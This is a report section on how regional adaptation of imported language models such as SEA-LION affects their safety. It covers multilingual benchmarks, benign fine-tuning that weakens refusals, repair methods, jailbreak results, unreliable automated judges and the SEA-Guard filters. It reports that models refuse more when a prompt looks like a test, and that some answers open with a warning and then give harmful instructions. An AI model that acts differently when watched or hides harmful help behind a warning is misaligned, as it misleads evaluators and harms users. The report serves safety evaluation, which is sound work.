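The most useful published comparison, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), covers other versions. It tested three SEA-LION models and the models they were built from. Some prompts were general ones translated from English, and native speakers wrote others about local topics. The paper measured how often answers were safe, which is broader than how often the model refused, because harmless advice in response to a harmful request also counts as safe.

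| SEA-LION model (base model) | General prompts in English | General prompts in Southeast Asian languages | Native speakers' prompts in those languages | Average across all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3, 9B (Gemma 2) | 95.9% → 94.1% | 91.8% → 90.1% | 72.1% → 81.3% | 85.7% → 88.7% |
| v3, 70B (Llama 3.1) | 90.9% → 96.3% | 83.6% → 94.2% | 70.9% → 80.9% | 82.9% → 91.4% |
| v4, 27B (Gemma 3) | 94.8% → 95.3% | 95.2% → 94.3% | 84.7% → 83.8% | 90.2% → 89.2% |

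The Llama version became safer on every test set. The smaller Gemma version improved on local topics but got slightly worse on general prompts, and v4 barely changed. Adapting a model to a new region therefore doesn't have to make it less safe. The small differences may mean little, though, because AI models judged the answers. Gemma 3 judged the answers on local topics in Southeast Asian languages, including its own.

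Neither Qwen version was in this comparison. For v4.8, AI Singapore tested whether the models could recognise unsafe text, and the larger model did better than its Nvidia base in five of seven languages. But a model can recognise harmful text and still write it when asked, as in the experiment described at the start.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken its safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several later studies that found the same, and points out that this is harder to prevent than damage from harmful examples. A company can screen its training data for toxic text, but the screen won't remove harmless examples, such as a question about pensions.

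One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with "I can't help" will usually go on to refuse, while one that begins by answering will usually continue. If a ministry trains a model on 50,000 pension questions, each with a helpful answer, every example trains the model to start answering at once, and none contains a refusal. Other researchers think that refusals depend on a small part of the model's weights, which training for another purpose can easily disrupt.

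*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that produces a refusal near the model's output. On this account, the damage is easy to cause but can be repaired.

Newer experiments show that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small models, from the Gemma and Llama families, on school maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, though their safety fell less than after training on harmful examples. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, cites a 2025 finding that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data in new languages, including invented ones, can also weaken safety.

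An importer can limit the damage during training with the method proposed in *RefusalGuard*, which preserves the internal patterns that the model uses to refuse. In the maths experiment, this method kept the models much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they still performed well at maths.

Another option is merging, which combines the weights of the adapted model with those of another model, such as the original. AI Singapore used merging for v4.5 and v4.8 but doesn't describe it as a safety measure. *BYOL* (2026), a study of adapting models to new languages, found that merging helped preserve safety behaviour learned in English, but that it probably cannot guarantee safety in other languages.

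Importers can also repair a model afterwards. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a method that edits a small share of the weights without further training. The researchers tested it on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages. Unsafe answers fell from 6 to 0 in English, from 31 to 4 in Vietnamese, from 69 to 30 in Thai and from 104 to 38 in Indonesian. In Hebrew they rose from 109 to 115, so a repair that works in one language still needs testing in others.

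### Do the refusals work in the importer's languages?

That Llama model was far less safe in Indonesian than in English before anyone adapted it. A country can therefore preserve all of an imported model's refusals and still leave its citizens poorly protected.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, the base of the first Qwen version of SEA-LION, refused 80.9% of harmful prompts in English but only 64.8% in Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages. Gemma 3 refused slightly more often in Tamil (74.9%) than in English (71.9%). A buyer who compared the two models only in English would have picked Qwen as the safer one.

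The same study found that refusals rose when the prompt made clear that the model was being tested. Qwen's refusal rate in Tamil rose to 88.4%, nearly closing the gap with English. An importer whose prompts are recognisable as tests could therefore conclude that a model is much safer in Tamil than it is in ordinary use.

The broadest official test of the problem is a joint exercise led by Singapore, with government AI institutes and offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent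 crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. However, both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages. Both were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

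In Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions. The AI model that the institutes used as an automated judge often wrongly accepted these answers. In one case, someone asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human judge thought the answer encouraged the act.

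The automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Share of answers on which the judges disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Disagreements this large matter for any importer that relies on automated testing, as most studies in this field do. An apparent drop of two points after adaptation could easily come from the automated judge. The exercise also ran only once per language, had few people check each answer, and used two models that are now old. Its organisers mainly wanted to improve testing methods, and they treat the results as indicative.

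A more recent benchmark, *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 models on 1,954 malicious prompts in Thai. The models included closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as SEA-LION v3 and several models adapted for Thai. About half of the prompts concerned Thai culture or society, and these got harmful answers more often than the general ones did. Closed models were usually safer than open ones, but SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a small open model adapted for Southeast Asia, was about as safe as the closed models. Adapted models were not consistently safer or less safe than their base models. The researchers suspect that the effect of adaptation depends on the quality of the training data and whether it includes safety examples.

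The best closed models may now refuse ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably in other languages as in English. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores both in English and across four languages, including English. The open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 in English and 0.60 across all four, so it averaged about 0.58 in the other three. A government that wants the most reliable refusals might therefore do better with a closed American model, but it would give up control over the weights.

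### The filter that Singapore added

Researchers from AI Singapore, Google and the Thai institute VISTEC have also built SEA-Guard, a set of safety classifiers for English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Ordinary classifiers often miss harm that takes local knowledge to recognise. In one example from *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a leading filter let through a prompt that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim.

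To train the classifiers, the team used a SEA-LION model to write prompts about local subjects such as food, festivals and politics, and four models to answer them. They labelled each example as safe, sensitive or harmful by running an AI judge ten times and combining the results. This produced 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers checked samples and found that about 8% had both poor writing and unreliable labels, mostly in Burmese.

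The team scored filters from 0 to 100 on how well they separated harmful prompts from others. On prompts about Southeast Asian culture, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 80.0, Alibaba's comparable filter scored 74.6 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 66.9. The SEA-Guard model scored only 61.7 on the hardest local-language prompts, which asked for content that breaks local norms. Several of the same researchers designed this test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. SEA-Guard doesn't cover Khmer or Lao.

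SEA-Guard shows that an importer can use foreign weights to build protection that the foreign developer did not offer. Its two smaller versions are based on a Qwen version of SEA-LION, and the largest on Gemma. But a company that downloads SEA-LION has to install the SEA-Guard filter separately.

The filter's effect also depends on how the company uses it. In the 2025 tests, blocking every prompt that Meta's Llama Guard filter flagged raised Gemma 3's share of safe answers from 91.5% to 96.8%. Letting the model answer flagged prompts with an added instruction to be careful raised it to 94.7%, but under this approach a person whose innocent question triggers the filter can still get an answer.

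Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful, and local standards can restrict legitimate speech. The 2025 benchmark required content to suit a country's traditions and regulations. Its reviewers judged it unsafe to request a blog post saying that criticising Buddhism is acceptable, but they disagreed about criticism of Thailand's royal family. *ThaiSafetyBench* lists content that might undermine reverence for the monarchy as a type of harm, and its public version omits those prompts to comply with Thai regulations. A Thai company could use the same kind of filter to stop a chatbot from insulting a minority or discussing the king.
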